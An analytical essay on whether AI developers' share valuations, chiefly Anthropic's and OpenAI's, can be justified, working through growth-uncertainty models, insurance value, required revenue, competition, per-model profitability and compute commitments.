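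Uncertainty about a company's growth raises the value of its shares because fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away. The shares can't be worth less than zero, but their value has no upper limit. *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* (Beltratti and Bezzecchi, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies, arguing that their shares become more valuable as the range of possible futures widens.

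*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) reconsiders the technology shares of the dot-com boom by examining how uncertainty about growth affects share prices. In one example, a share costs 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20%. If investors were certain about growth, the price would be justified only by growth of 18% a year. If they were unsure, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points, average growth of 13.06% would be enough.

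The fastest growth rate that Pástor and Veronesi allow in that example is almost exactly 20%, where the formula gives an infinite answer. The fastest 7% of the possible growth rates account for more than 60% of the share's value, so an investor who ruled them out would pay much less.

Their full model avoids infinite values by assuming that a company's unusually high profits slowly fade and that competition could end them at any time. They find that uncertainty still raises a company's value in this model, even if it also raises the discount rate. They conclude that the uncertainty needed to explain the Nasdaq index's peak in March 2000 was high but plausible. They claim only that the prices alone don't prove that investors were less than fully rational.

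By October 2002 the index had fallen by 78%. A price can therefore be reasonable at the time and still lead to a terrible loss, which is another reason to keep the stake small. Prices that depend on uncertain growth also move a lot when opinions about that growth change slightly. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with an even chance of 1% or 9% growth, valued at a discount rate of 10%. If the chance of 9% growth falls from 50% to 40%, the share's value falls 16%, from $55.56 to $46.67. The column predicts that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

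The argument fits AI developers well in one respect, since few companies have had such a wide range of possible futures. But uncertainty adds value only if it leaves the average forecast unchanged. A new doubt about whether OpenAI can pay its bills widens the range but also lowers the average, so it may well reduce the value. In the model, companies also issue no new shares, whereas AI developers have sold many to cover their costs. Each sale gives new shareholders part of the potential gain that makes uncertainty valuable.

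### AI shares as insurance

The other argument for paying more for AI shares is that they can insure people against losing their income to AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models how much this might add to their price.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. He wrote the preface and most of an appendix, gave the agents an outline and a set of tests, and corrected a few errors by hand. He warns in the preface that one result, about when people would try to block AI development, is wrong as written. The calculation of share prices doesn't depend on that result. The underlying idea comes from a 2012 paper by the economists Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas on how new companies take income from existing workers and investors.

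In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less than before. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. Because the household is poorer, it values each extra dollar about three times as much as before, so it is willing to pay a high price for AI shares in advance.

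| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, as a multiple of dividends | Price of other shares, as a multiple of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures assume that a singularity never causes human extinction. If one in five singularities did, the AI multiple in the last row would fall to 20.5, because insurance has no value if no one survives to use it.

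The results depend heavily on how bad the singularity is for the household. In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's own consumption halves. AI shares then become so valuable as insurance that their price in the model is infinite, as in Durand's problem.

The model also assumes that the household can't buy a stake in much of the AI that will displace it, because founders and early investors hold it privately or because the companies don't exist yet. If people could buy stakes in all of it, most of the extra value would disappear. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 loosened this limit slightly by letting ordinary investors buy into a leading developer. The model also treats AI shares as a single group, so it gives no reason to think that any particular company would pay out.

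If people expected the state to tax AI's owners and distribute the money, they would have less to fear from losing their jobs, so they would pay less for the shares as insurance. In Chen's model, such transfers could work even if the government wasted much of the money, because there would be so much more to share.

Many of the people who most need this insurance can't afford enough of it. If someone who earns $60,000 a year put their entire savings of $5,000 into AI shares and the shares rose tenfold, they would have $50,000, less than a year's pay. Wealthier investors can buy more, but they depend less on their wages.

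Even at the top of Chen's range, where AI shares cost twice as much as others relative to their dividends, the need for insurance could explain only about half of their price. The profits investors expect from Anthropic would still have to justify about $750 billion of its $1.5 trillion valuation.

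## The revenue that the prices require, and who would earn it

People might pay something for AI shares as insurance, but profits have to justify the rest of the price. A reverse valuation shows how much revenue that would take.

### Working backwards from a price

Suppose a company is valued at $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its share sale, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The company produces no free cash flow for ten years, then produces free cash flow that grows by 2% a year forever.

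1. Money that earns 10% a year for ten years grows 2.59 times, so the company has to be worth about $3.89 trillion at the end of year ten.
2. At a 10% discount rate and 2% growth, a company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 times the next year's free cash flow. It therefore has to produce $311 billion in year eleven, which means reaching a pace of about $305 billion a year by the end of year ten.
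3. If 30 cents of each dollar of revenue is left as free cash flow (a 30% margin), the company needs revenue of about $1.02 trillion a year.

That is 15 times Anthropic's sales pace in the third quarter of 2026, and about 40% more than the yearly sales of Amazon, which sells more than any other company. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs reached a similar figure for SpaceX, which owns xAI. He calculated that a price of $1.75 trillion would require sales of at least $1.1 trillion by 2035 (Fortune, 2026).

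The revenue the company needs depends heavily on the assumptions. It needs $1.64 trillion if the wait is 15 years, and $2.58 trillion if the wait is ten years but investors want 15% a year.

Comparing a company's price with its current profits sets a much lower bar. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, considered a valuation of $2 trillion, which at 30 times earnings would require a profit of about $67 billion a year. That profit would justify the price if Anthropic were earning it now, but investors who have to wait ten years need several times as much.

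### Peterson's calculation

Peterson includes the cash that the companies make or lose during the ten years. The formula is

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the company's price, and λ is the fraction of it that the operating business has to support. The sum covers years one to ten. Rₜ is revenue in year t, mₜ is the share of revenue left as free cash flow, and r is the discount rate. The last term is the value of all free cash flow after year ten, assuming that cash flow grows at a steady rate g. Setting q below 1 gives those later years less weight.

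OpenAI was priced at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, and Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 round. Annual revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and each company's revenue grows at a constant annual rate. In the reference case, the margin rises steadily from −10% to 25%, the discount rate is 15%, and cash flow grows by 2% a year after year ten. The business has to support the whole price, and the later years count in full.

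| Assumptions | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case: 15% discount rate, 25% final margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% discount rate, 40% final margin | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% final margin | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% final margin | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |
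| Reference case, but no positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $3.07 trillion |
| Reference case, but cash after year ten counts for half | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |
| Reference case, but the business supports only 75% of the price | $0.98 trillion | $1.09 trillion | $2.07 trillion |

In the reference case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. With the lower discount rate and the higher margin, 31% and 23% are enough.

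About three quarters of each company's value in the reference case comes from cash it would produce after year ten. To justify its price, a company would therefore have to reach $1.3 trillion of revenue and then hold its position for many years against rivals that may not exist yet.

OpenAI's near-term losses are a fairly small part of what its future revenue has to justify. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that the company projected a free cash flow deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Spreading that deficit over the first five years raises the revenue OpenAI needs by about a quarter, to $1.63 trillion. Lowering the discount rate from 15% to 10% reduces the required revenue by much more. The losses are still dangerous, because OpenAI has to find the cash to cover them.

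Prices have risen since those rounds. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and OpenAI the $1.25 trillion it was seeking in October, the same formula requires about $4.3 trillion of combined revenue in the reference case. With the lower discount rate and higher margin, it requires about $1.1 trillion. The companies' recent revenue growth hardly changes the reference figures, because doubling the starting revenue lowers them by only 2% to 3%.

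### The share of AI spending this implies

Peterson then compares the combined $2.79 trillion and $733 billion with what customers might spend in 2036 on all AI software and services, including finished work. That total is unknown, so Peterson uses three possible values.

| Total AI spending in 2036 | Share needed for $2.79 trillion | Share needed for $733 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% (impossible) | 36.6% |
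| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

The research firm Gartner forecast about $1 trillion of such spending for 2026, though that figure may include some sales between businesses that the table leaves out. Reaching $5 trillion in ten years would take growth of about 17% a year.

Much of what customers spend on AI goes to consultants and software firms that build on the models. For OpenAI and Anthropic to receive 56% of all spending, model developers might have to receive 80% of it, and the two companies would then need 70% of the developers' share. Google and every other developer would split the remaining 30%. A 15% share of all spending is far easier to imagine. For example, developers could receive half of all spending, and the two companies could get 30% of that half.

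Subscriptions would supply little of the revenue. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Even with 200 million consumer subscriptions at an average of $144 a year and 100 million business seats at $240 a year, it would earn $52.8 billion a year, or 4% of what it needs in the reference case. The other $1.27 trillion would have to come from customers who pay for each use of the models through their own software. Even in the easiest case, those customers would have to spend about $295 billion.

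### Income beyond selling access

The companies may not have to rely on selling access. Peterson searched 61 public documents for signs of other income. OpenAI's advertising test reached an annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks, which is less than 0.01% of the revenue in the reference case. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never sold advertisements and that its prospectus gives no sign that it will.

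A developer could also own businesses that use its models. OpenAI has a stake in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses provide accounting and IT services, and it controls a separate company that installs AI for customers. Accenture, a large consultancy that does similar work, produced $10.9 billion in cash in 2025 after buying property and equipment. OpenAI would need about 30 times that in the reference case. Outside investors in the installation company are reportedly guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5%, which could reduce what is left for OpenAI.

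Science might pay better, because a successful drug can earn far more than it cost to run the AI used to find it. But the AI developer needs a contractual right to some of that money. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the two companies reported cutting the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the revenue.

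Customers can also build their own models. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI's models in 2025 in favour of its own, because it needed AI built around its robots. Companies for which AI is most valuable may have the strongest reasons to do the same. These other sources of income are real possibilities, but nothing made public so far suggests they could supply hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Damodaran's estimates

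Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, made a similar calculation in August 2026, when investors expected Anthropic to go public at $2 trillion. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he found that to justify that price, Anthropic would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion if the AI market took ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it took 15. He used a discount rate of 10% and an after-tax operating margin of 30%.

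For the same $2 trillion price, Peterson calculates a required revenue of $3.12 trillion in the reference case and $820 billion with the lower discount rate and higher margin. Most of the difference between Peterson's reference case and Damodaran's estimate comes from the inputs. With Damodaran's discount rate and margin, Peterson's formula gives about $1.1 trillion, close to Damodaran's own answer.

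The discount rate matters so much because a higher rate both raises the sum investors require at the end of the ten years and lowers the value of each dollar earned after that. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% multiplies the cash needed in the simple example by about 2.5. The two margins also measure slightly different things. Damodaran's is operating profit after tax, while Peterson's is free cash flow, which is harder to reach for a company still building data centres.

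Neither calculation includes the chance of failure, except through a higher discount rate. Suppose investors use a 10% discount rate and give Anthropic an even chance of reaching the required revenue, and the shares would otherwise be worthless. The revenue needed in the successful case then doubles, from $1.02 trillion to $2.03 trillion in the simple example.

Damodaran also did the calculation for all companies that sell AI products and services, assuming investors value them at $5 trillion in total. At a 20% margin, they would need combined revenue of $5 trillion after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after 15. Several companies can each have a plausible forecast that counts on the same customers, which is easier to notice when looking at the whole industry than at one company at a time.

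In June, Damodaran had estimated the market for AI products and services at $3 trillion to $4 trillion, in *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026). If that is right, the industry can't earn the $5 trillion in revenue that its price requires. A 30% margin could justify the price by lowering the required revenue to about $3.3 trillion. But Damodaran had just cut his expected margin for xAI from 45% to 25%, citing competition and the high cost of delivering AI services. Together, these estimates suggest that AI companies are overpriced as a group, although Damodaran says this approach can't settle whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion.

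### Markets measured in wages

AI companies' own estimates of their markets are far larger. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, it put the market for AI business applications at $22.7 trillion, about 70% of US economic output, according to *Portents Of Doom* (2026). Damodaran called a $22 trillion market for xAI "more hallucination than estimate". Oninvest reported that SpaceX put the market for AI of all kinds at $26 trillion, which Damodaran thought would require AI to replace almost the whole workforce. He forecast revenue of $160 billion for xAI.

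Anthropic planned to tell investors that its market exceeds $30 trillion. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic will pitch IPO investors an addressable market above $30T* (2026) reports that the company calculated this figure by counting the value of the human work its models could do, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering. The revenue that Anthropic's price requires looks modest by comparison, since even the $2.3 trillion that Peterson's formula gives for a $1.5 trillion valuation is less than 8% of $30 trillion.

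Companies replace people with AI largely because it costs less, so its suppliers can't expect to earn as much as the workers did. If AI does a $100,000 job for $10,000, the employer saves $90,000 and the developer's revenue is at most $10,000. If AI did all of the $30 trillion of work at a tenth of the present cost, its suppliers would take in $3 trillion, which is within Damodaran's range.

When work gets cheaper, people buy more of it. A small firm that cannot afford a full-time lawyer might use an AI lawyer every day. So the market could be larger than $3 trillion, but today's wages are a poor guide to how much larger.

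### Who keeps the gains

The companies that develop the models might earn little even if the market is very large. CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026) argues that analysts should ask whether AI will support lasting profits rather than whether it will transform business.

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out. If rivals can easily copy an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns what Teece called complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution networks or repair services. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, lost to companies that already sold and serviced hospital equipment, and left the business within a decade.

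For AI, the complementary assets include data centres, existing relationships with corporate customers, and the customers' own records and procedures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centres and already sell to most large companies. Google also develops leading models, so it can profit from both the models and the complementary assets. Developers are trying to build some of these assets themselves. Peterson notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers who will build AI systems with customers.

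The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) that American businesses had captured a minuscule fraction of the benefits of technological progress. In an earlier version of the research, he estimated that fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Competition had passed nearly all the rest on to consumers through lower prices and better products.

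In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic together would produce about $697 billion of free cash flow in year ten. If that were 2.2% of the benefits of their technology, those benefits would be worth about $32 trillion a year, roughly the output of the whole US economy. In the easiest case, they would be worth about $13 trillion a year. Both figures assume that the two companies keep everything innovators earn from AI, with nothing left for chipmakers or other developers.

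Nordhaus's figure is an average for most of the economy over half a century, and it includes many small improvements that rivals copied quickly. A company with strong patents or a dominant product can keep much more. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept 10% of the benefits, benefits of $7 trillion a year would be enough in the reference case. The average therefore doesn't show that the two companies will keep only a small share, but anyone who forecasts a large one needs a specific reason to expect weak competition.

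### What the cloud companies take

Anthropic already shares part of its revenue with companies that own complementary assets. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026). The two companies kept about 16% of those sales, or $351 million.

These fees were less than 8% of Anthropic's total revenue, and in return the company reached customers it might not have found alone. Rijo reports that payments for compute were 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for future capacity.

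Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic and develop models that compete with it. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that this could affect how they allocate computing capacity and how hard they promote its models, 龙 reports. A partner that knows what a customer pays for Claude could more easily offer its own model for slightly less. But their stakes in Anthropic also give both companies a reason to want it to do well. In one quarter of early 2026, Amazon recorded more income from that investment than from its advertising business, according to Rijo.

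### Competition from open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. Some developers publish them, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model without paying the developer. Cloud companies can then compete to offer the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of the computing.

A modest fall in prices can greatly reduce the profits of a developer of closed models. Suppose it earns $100 in revenue and spends $75, leaving a margin of 25%. If competition forces it to cut prices by 20%, it earns $80 for the same work, still spends $75, and has a margin of about 6%. At that margin, it would need four times its original revenue to produce the same free cash flow.

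There are some signs of this pressure. In July 2026 Vercel, a company that routes its customers' requests to different AI models, reported that open-weight models handled 29% of the volume. The amount of text OpenAI's models processed through Vercel nearly doubled between June and July, but Peterson calculates that its value at published prices rose only about 15%. Vercel makes switching between models easy, so its customers are probably unusually willing to switch, and other businesses may be less sensitive to price.

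Open-weight models still need expensive computers and people to run them, and their developers could stop publishing the weights, especially if they caught up with the best closed models. Damodaran expects the market to split, with basic AI competing mostly on cost and closed models keeping more pricing power in expensive, specialised work. A company might use a cheap open model to sort its email and pay much more for a closed one to prepare its tax filings, where a mistake could be costly.

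This protects closed developers only while the best model is noticeably better at work that customers care about. Transformative AI could weaken that protection, because once an open-weight model could do most human work well, many employers would have little reason to pay extra for a better one.

### Why developers might keep more

Prices fall to the cost of production only when suppliers can meet all demand, and computing capacity is scarce. Peterson estimates that OpenAI's revenue could reach about $100 billion a year by the end of 2028 if its planned data centres open on time and revenue per unit of capacity stays at its 2025 level. Revenue would then grow by about 72% a year, compared with 49% in the reference case.

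But scarcity also benefits data centre owners and chipmakers, who can charge developers more. Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter on compute bought at short notice. Long contracts at fixed prices give a developer some protection, but most of the money committed may be due even if demand falls. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. An earlier count found at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay however much compute it used.

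There is not yet enough computing capacity to meet the largest revenue forecasts. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, earning $1.32 trillion would take about 125 gigawatts, 13 times what OpenAI is expected to have at the end of 2028. Better models might earn far more from each gigawatt, which is one way transformative AI could make the forecasts achievable.

Anthropic's costs have grown more slowly relative to revenue than sceptics expected. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder* reports that Damodaran doubts AI can grow as profitably as ordinary software, because each additional use requires computing. *Portents Of Doom* argues that developers inflated demand with subsidies they could no longer afford. Yet Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, as sales grew much faster than costs.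 By September its margin was reportedly above 80% before deducting the cloud companies' share and the cost of training new models. These figures make large subsidies across its business seem unlikely, although Anthropic must keep paying for training if it wants to stay ahead.

Anthropic's revenue growth is the other strong evidence. Its sales pace rose from $47 billion a year in May to $68 billion in the third quarter. That increase was more than Peterson's reference case required in a full year. To justify the $1.5 trillion price, revenue now has to grow about 42% a year for ten years in that case, or 24% a year with the lower discount rate and higher margin. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) thought Anthropic might become the first company worth $6 trillion. On Damodaran's assumptions, that would take about $3.6 trillion of revenue in ten years.

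Existing customers have driven much of the growth. They were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many large customers have no long-term contract, so they could cut their spending as quickly as they raised it, particularly if a cheaper model became good enough.

Models that do whole jobs could make customers less likely to leave. A programmer can switch to another model in minutes, but a bank that had handed its loan processing, records and procedures to one developer's AI would have to move and test the whole system first. Damodaran expects products built around a client's own data to keep their pricing power longer.

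Developers could also charge for finished work and be paid from wage budgets, which are much larger than software budgets. If the AI cost $10,000 a year to run and did a job that pays $100,000, a developer with no close rival might charge $60,000. It would keep $50,000 a year after running costs, and the employer would still save $40,000. With two equally good suppliers and plenty of capacity, the price could fall close to $10,000, leaving the developer almost nothing even though the work would be just as valuable to the employer.

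## What would count as a viable plan

A developer that might one day charge for doing whole jobs has to stay in business until then. A large potential payoff doesn't ensure that it will, so its plan has to show four other things.

| What the plan has to show | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Customers pay more than it costs to serve them | Revenue, compared with the cost of running the models |
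| Research spending pays off | What each model earns before a better one replaces it, compared with what it cost to develop |
| The money will last | Cash and dependable funding, compared with bills the company can't avoid |
| The company keeps some value if transformative AI comes late | The profit it could make from ordinary customers alone |

McDonald asks whether a company has a path to profit that it could take if it needed to, even if it prefers to keep growing for now. Altman gave founders much the same advice in 2014, when he was president of Y Combinator, which backs young companies. He told them to keep "profitability in grasp", close enough that they could reach it before their next funding round.

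A plan also contains forecasts that people can compare with results. In June 2026 McDonald cited a report that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year. Its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters alone came to $21 billion. The two figures may not measure the same kind of loss, but the gap suggests that OpenAI is losing much more than it forecast.

### Losses as investment

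The best defence of the losses is that much of the spending is meant to produce income in later years. A company can spread the cost of a data centre over several years in its accounts, but it usually has to record the full cost of research immediately. If its research budget grows fast enough, it can report a loss every year even though each project eventually makes a profit.

Amodei applies this argument to AI models. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an invented example he gave in August 2025, in which a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and takes in $200 million from it in 2024. But in 2024 it also spends $1 billion training the next model, so it reports a large loss. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "each model makes money, but the company loses money," and gave another invented example. A model that cost $1 billion to train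 brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion, while its successor costs $10 billion.

The table extends the idea to three years, with slower growth than Amodei's. Each model costs four times as much to train as the one before and goes on sale the following year. It then brings in four times what it cost to train, and costs as much to run as it did to train.

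| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the model on sale | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |
| Cost of running it | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Cost of training it, paid the year before | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| **Profit on the model** | **$2 billion** | **$8 billion** | **$32 billion** |
| Cost of training the next model | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |
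| **Company's result for the year** | **−$1 billion** | **−$4 billion** | **−$16 billion** |

Every model makes a good profit, yet the company's losses grow sixteenfold because each year it trains a model that costs four times as much as the one it is selling. If it held training costs at $64 billion in year 4 and revenue quadrupled again, it would make a profit of $128 billion that year.

A company whose models never earn back their costs also reports growing losses, so we can't tell from the losses alone whether a company's models are profitable. In the example, three things could make a profitable model unprofitable.

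- **A short life.** A model needs four months on sale to earn back its training cost. If a rival overtakes it after three, it loses money.
- **Lower prices.** If competition halves the price and customers buy no more than before, a model only breaks even.
- **Growth that stops.** The company has already spent $64 billion on the model it will sell in year 4. If that model brings in no more than the last one did, it earns $48 billion after running costs, $16 billion less than it cost to train.

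After a disappointment like that, the company could try to become profitable by spending less on the next model. Patel doubted this would work, because customers pay high prices only for the best models. A laboratory that stopped training might make money for two months and then lose its customers to rivals.

Amodei replied that training costs must eventually level off for everyone, since spending on compute can't keep growing much faster than the economy. He also thinks extra research spending brings diminishing improvements, which gives companies a reason to stop before it uses up all their income. He expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, with positive but not astronomical profits. That forecast is reasonable, but it depends on rivals also slowing down. A single well-funded competitor that kept spending could force the others to follow.

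Amodei made one exception, for AI models that could themselves build AI models, because that ability might spread through the economy until no company had lasting protection from competitors. AI that could do most human work could probably build AI models too. So the argument that each model pays for itself is more convincing for the years before transformative AI than for the period when the largest profits are supposed to arrive.

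### Whether actual models earn back their cost

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so they counted all its revenue during those four months and estimated the costs, mostly from press reports.

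| GPT-5's four months as the main model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for running the models | $4 billion |
| Left after compute | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, excluding research | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Customers paid more for GPT-5 than the computing cost, but not nearly enough to cover the $5 billion spent on research. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn the money back, even before paying for staff and marketing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

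The result depends on how much research spending is counted as a cost of GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion probably helped later models, and GPT-5 benefited from earlier work that the estimate leaves out. Sevilla and colleagues accept that any way of dividing the spending between models is partly arbitrary, and they think an unprofitable model can still be a good investment if it leads to a better one. Their estimate is still good evidence that OpenAI's models weren't clearly paying for themselves in 2025.

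More recent figures from Anthropic look much better. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent another $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. That left about $4.2 billion for salaries, the cloud companies' share of sales and everything else.

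Anthropic's customers therefore paid for the compute behind its next models as well as its current ones, which is more than Amodei's argument requires. OpenAI's costs are still about twice its revenue, so it depends much more on future models earning far more than its current ones.

### Amazon and Uber

People who defend heavy losses often cite Amazon, which lost about $1.4 billion in 2000 on sales of about $2.8 billion and made its first full-year profit in 2003. Uber is a more extreme case. Sevilla and colleagues note that it built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023.

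Both companies used low prices to attract customers. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), Amazon offered free shipping and for years charged no sales tax in most American states, but eventually had to charge enough to cover its costs. McDonald thinks that Amazon already had a workable way to profit early on but chose to put growth first. If he is right, its losses were much less risky than those of a company that has yet to find a way to profit.

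OpenAI's projected free cash flow deficit for 2026 to 2030 is $278 billion, more than eight times Uber's $32.5 billion in losses, over about a third of the time. The comparison is rough because Uber's figure is for accounting losses and OpenAI's is for cash. OpenAI's revenue is also growing quickly, and a larger business can support larger losses, but far fewer investors can supply $278 billion than $32.5 billion.

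An AI model also loses its value faster than most of what Amazon paid for. When a competitor builds something better, a warehouse remains useful, but a model may lose many of its customers within months. And Amazon and Uber are famous partly because they survived. Many other companies that lost money for years went bankrupt, so these two are weak evidence that the next one will survive.

### A forecast that comes true a year late

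Data centres take a year or two to build, so developers have to order compute before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

Amodei said Anthropic couldn't order compute on that assumption. If it agreed to pay $1 trillion a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or reaching the target a year late, would also bankrupt it.

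In a smaller example, a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year and $100 billion in cash. It expects revenue to triple next year, so it signs contracts for $150 billion of compute. Its other costs are $20 billion.

| | Revenue triples on time | Revenue triples a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue next year | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Compute and other costs | $170 billion | $170 billion |
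| Result | profit of $10 billion | loss of $110 billion |
| Cash left | $110 billion | none, with $10 billion still to pay |

The developer correctly predicted how much customers would eventually spend, but it ran out of money before they spent that much. If it had ordered only $80 billion of compute, the delay would have cost it $40 billion and it would have survived. But with that smaller order, it would have had to turn many customers away if demand had arrived on time.

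Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it a little less than fivefold over a full year. Even at that rate, the company could have gone bankrupt if it had ordered enough compute for another tenfold increase.

Amodei, a chief executive, expects extremely capable AI soon but still refuses to bet his company on when the revenue will arrive. He thought there was roughly an even chance that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance that it would within ten. He was much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. That might take a year or two, or possibly five, because customers have to adopt it and some products, such as new drugs, still have to go through trials.

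Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Growth should therefore be better than planned about nine times in ten. But the company has to make such forecasts repeatedly, and if each year carried a separate 10% chance of growth below the planned case, the chance of at least one such year in five would be 41%. Anthropic would then need spare cash or new funding to get through.

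Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Customers may go to competitors, and the company may have to buy compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. A shortfall in customers can also erase a company's profit, even when compute isn't wildly oversupplied. In another of Amodei's examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers, and takes in $150 billion. If revenue were one third lower, the $50 billion profit would disappear.

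### The bills already agreed

Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, by the time it sold shares to the public. EconoTimes gives the timetable for these commitments from the company's amended prospectus.

| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year |
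| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

The amount due in the first 12 months is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The company can probably pay it, because revenue is still growing and the share sale and private placement brought in about $119.5 billion. The payments due in the following years are harder to cover. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. If it meets that forecast, commitments of $117 billion would take about 60% of its revenue, leaving around $78 billion for everything else.

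If revenue instead stayed at $68 billion, these commitments would exceed it by $49 billion a year. The $119.5 billion would cover that gap for less than two and a half years, even if Anthropic had no other costs. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, warned that the company had plenty of cash for now but would probably use it up quickly if it couldn't raise more.

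Anthropic could avoid some of these payments, but not all. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens late, those payments start later too. But if the data centre opens on time and customers come later than expected, Anthropic still has to pay on schedule.

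Most of Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment. This lowers its income from each sale but makes it more reliable.

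OpenAI's projected deficit averages about $56 billion a year over five years. The $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026 would cover less than half of the total, leaving $156 billion to raise. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought in October, OpenAI could raise that by selling new investors about 11% of the company. If its valuation fell to $250 billion, it would have to sell them about 38%. The company might survive in either case, but at the lower valuation its existing shareholders would have a much smaller share of any later success.

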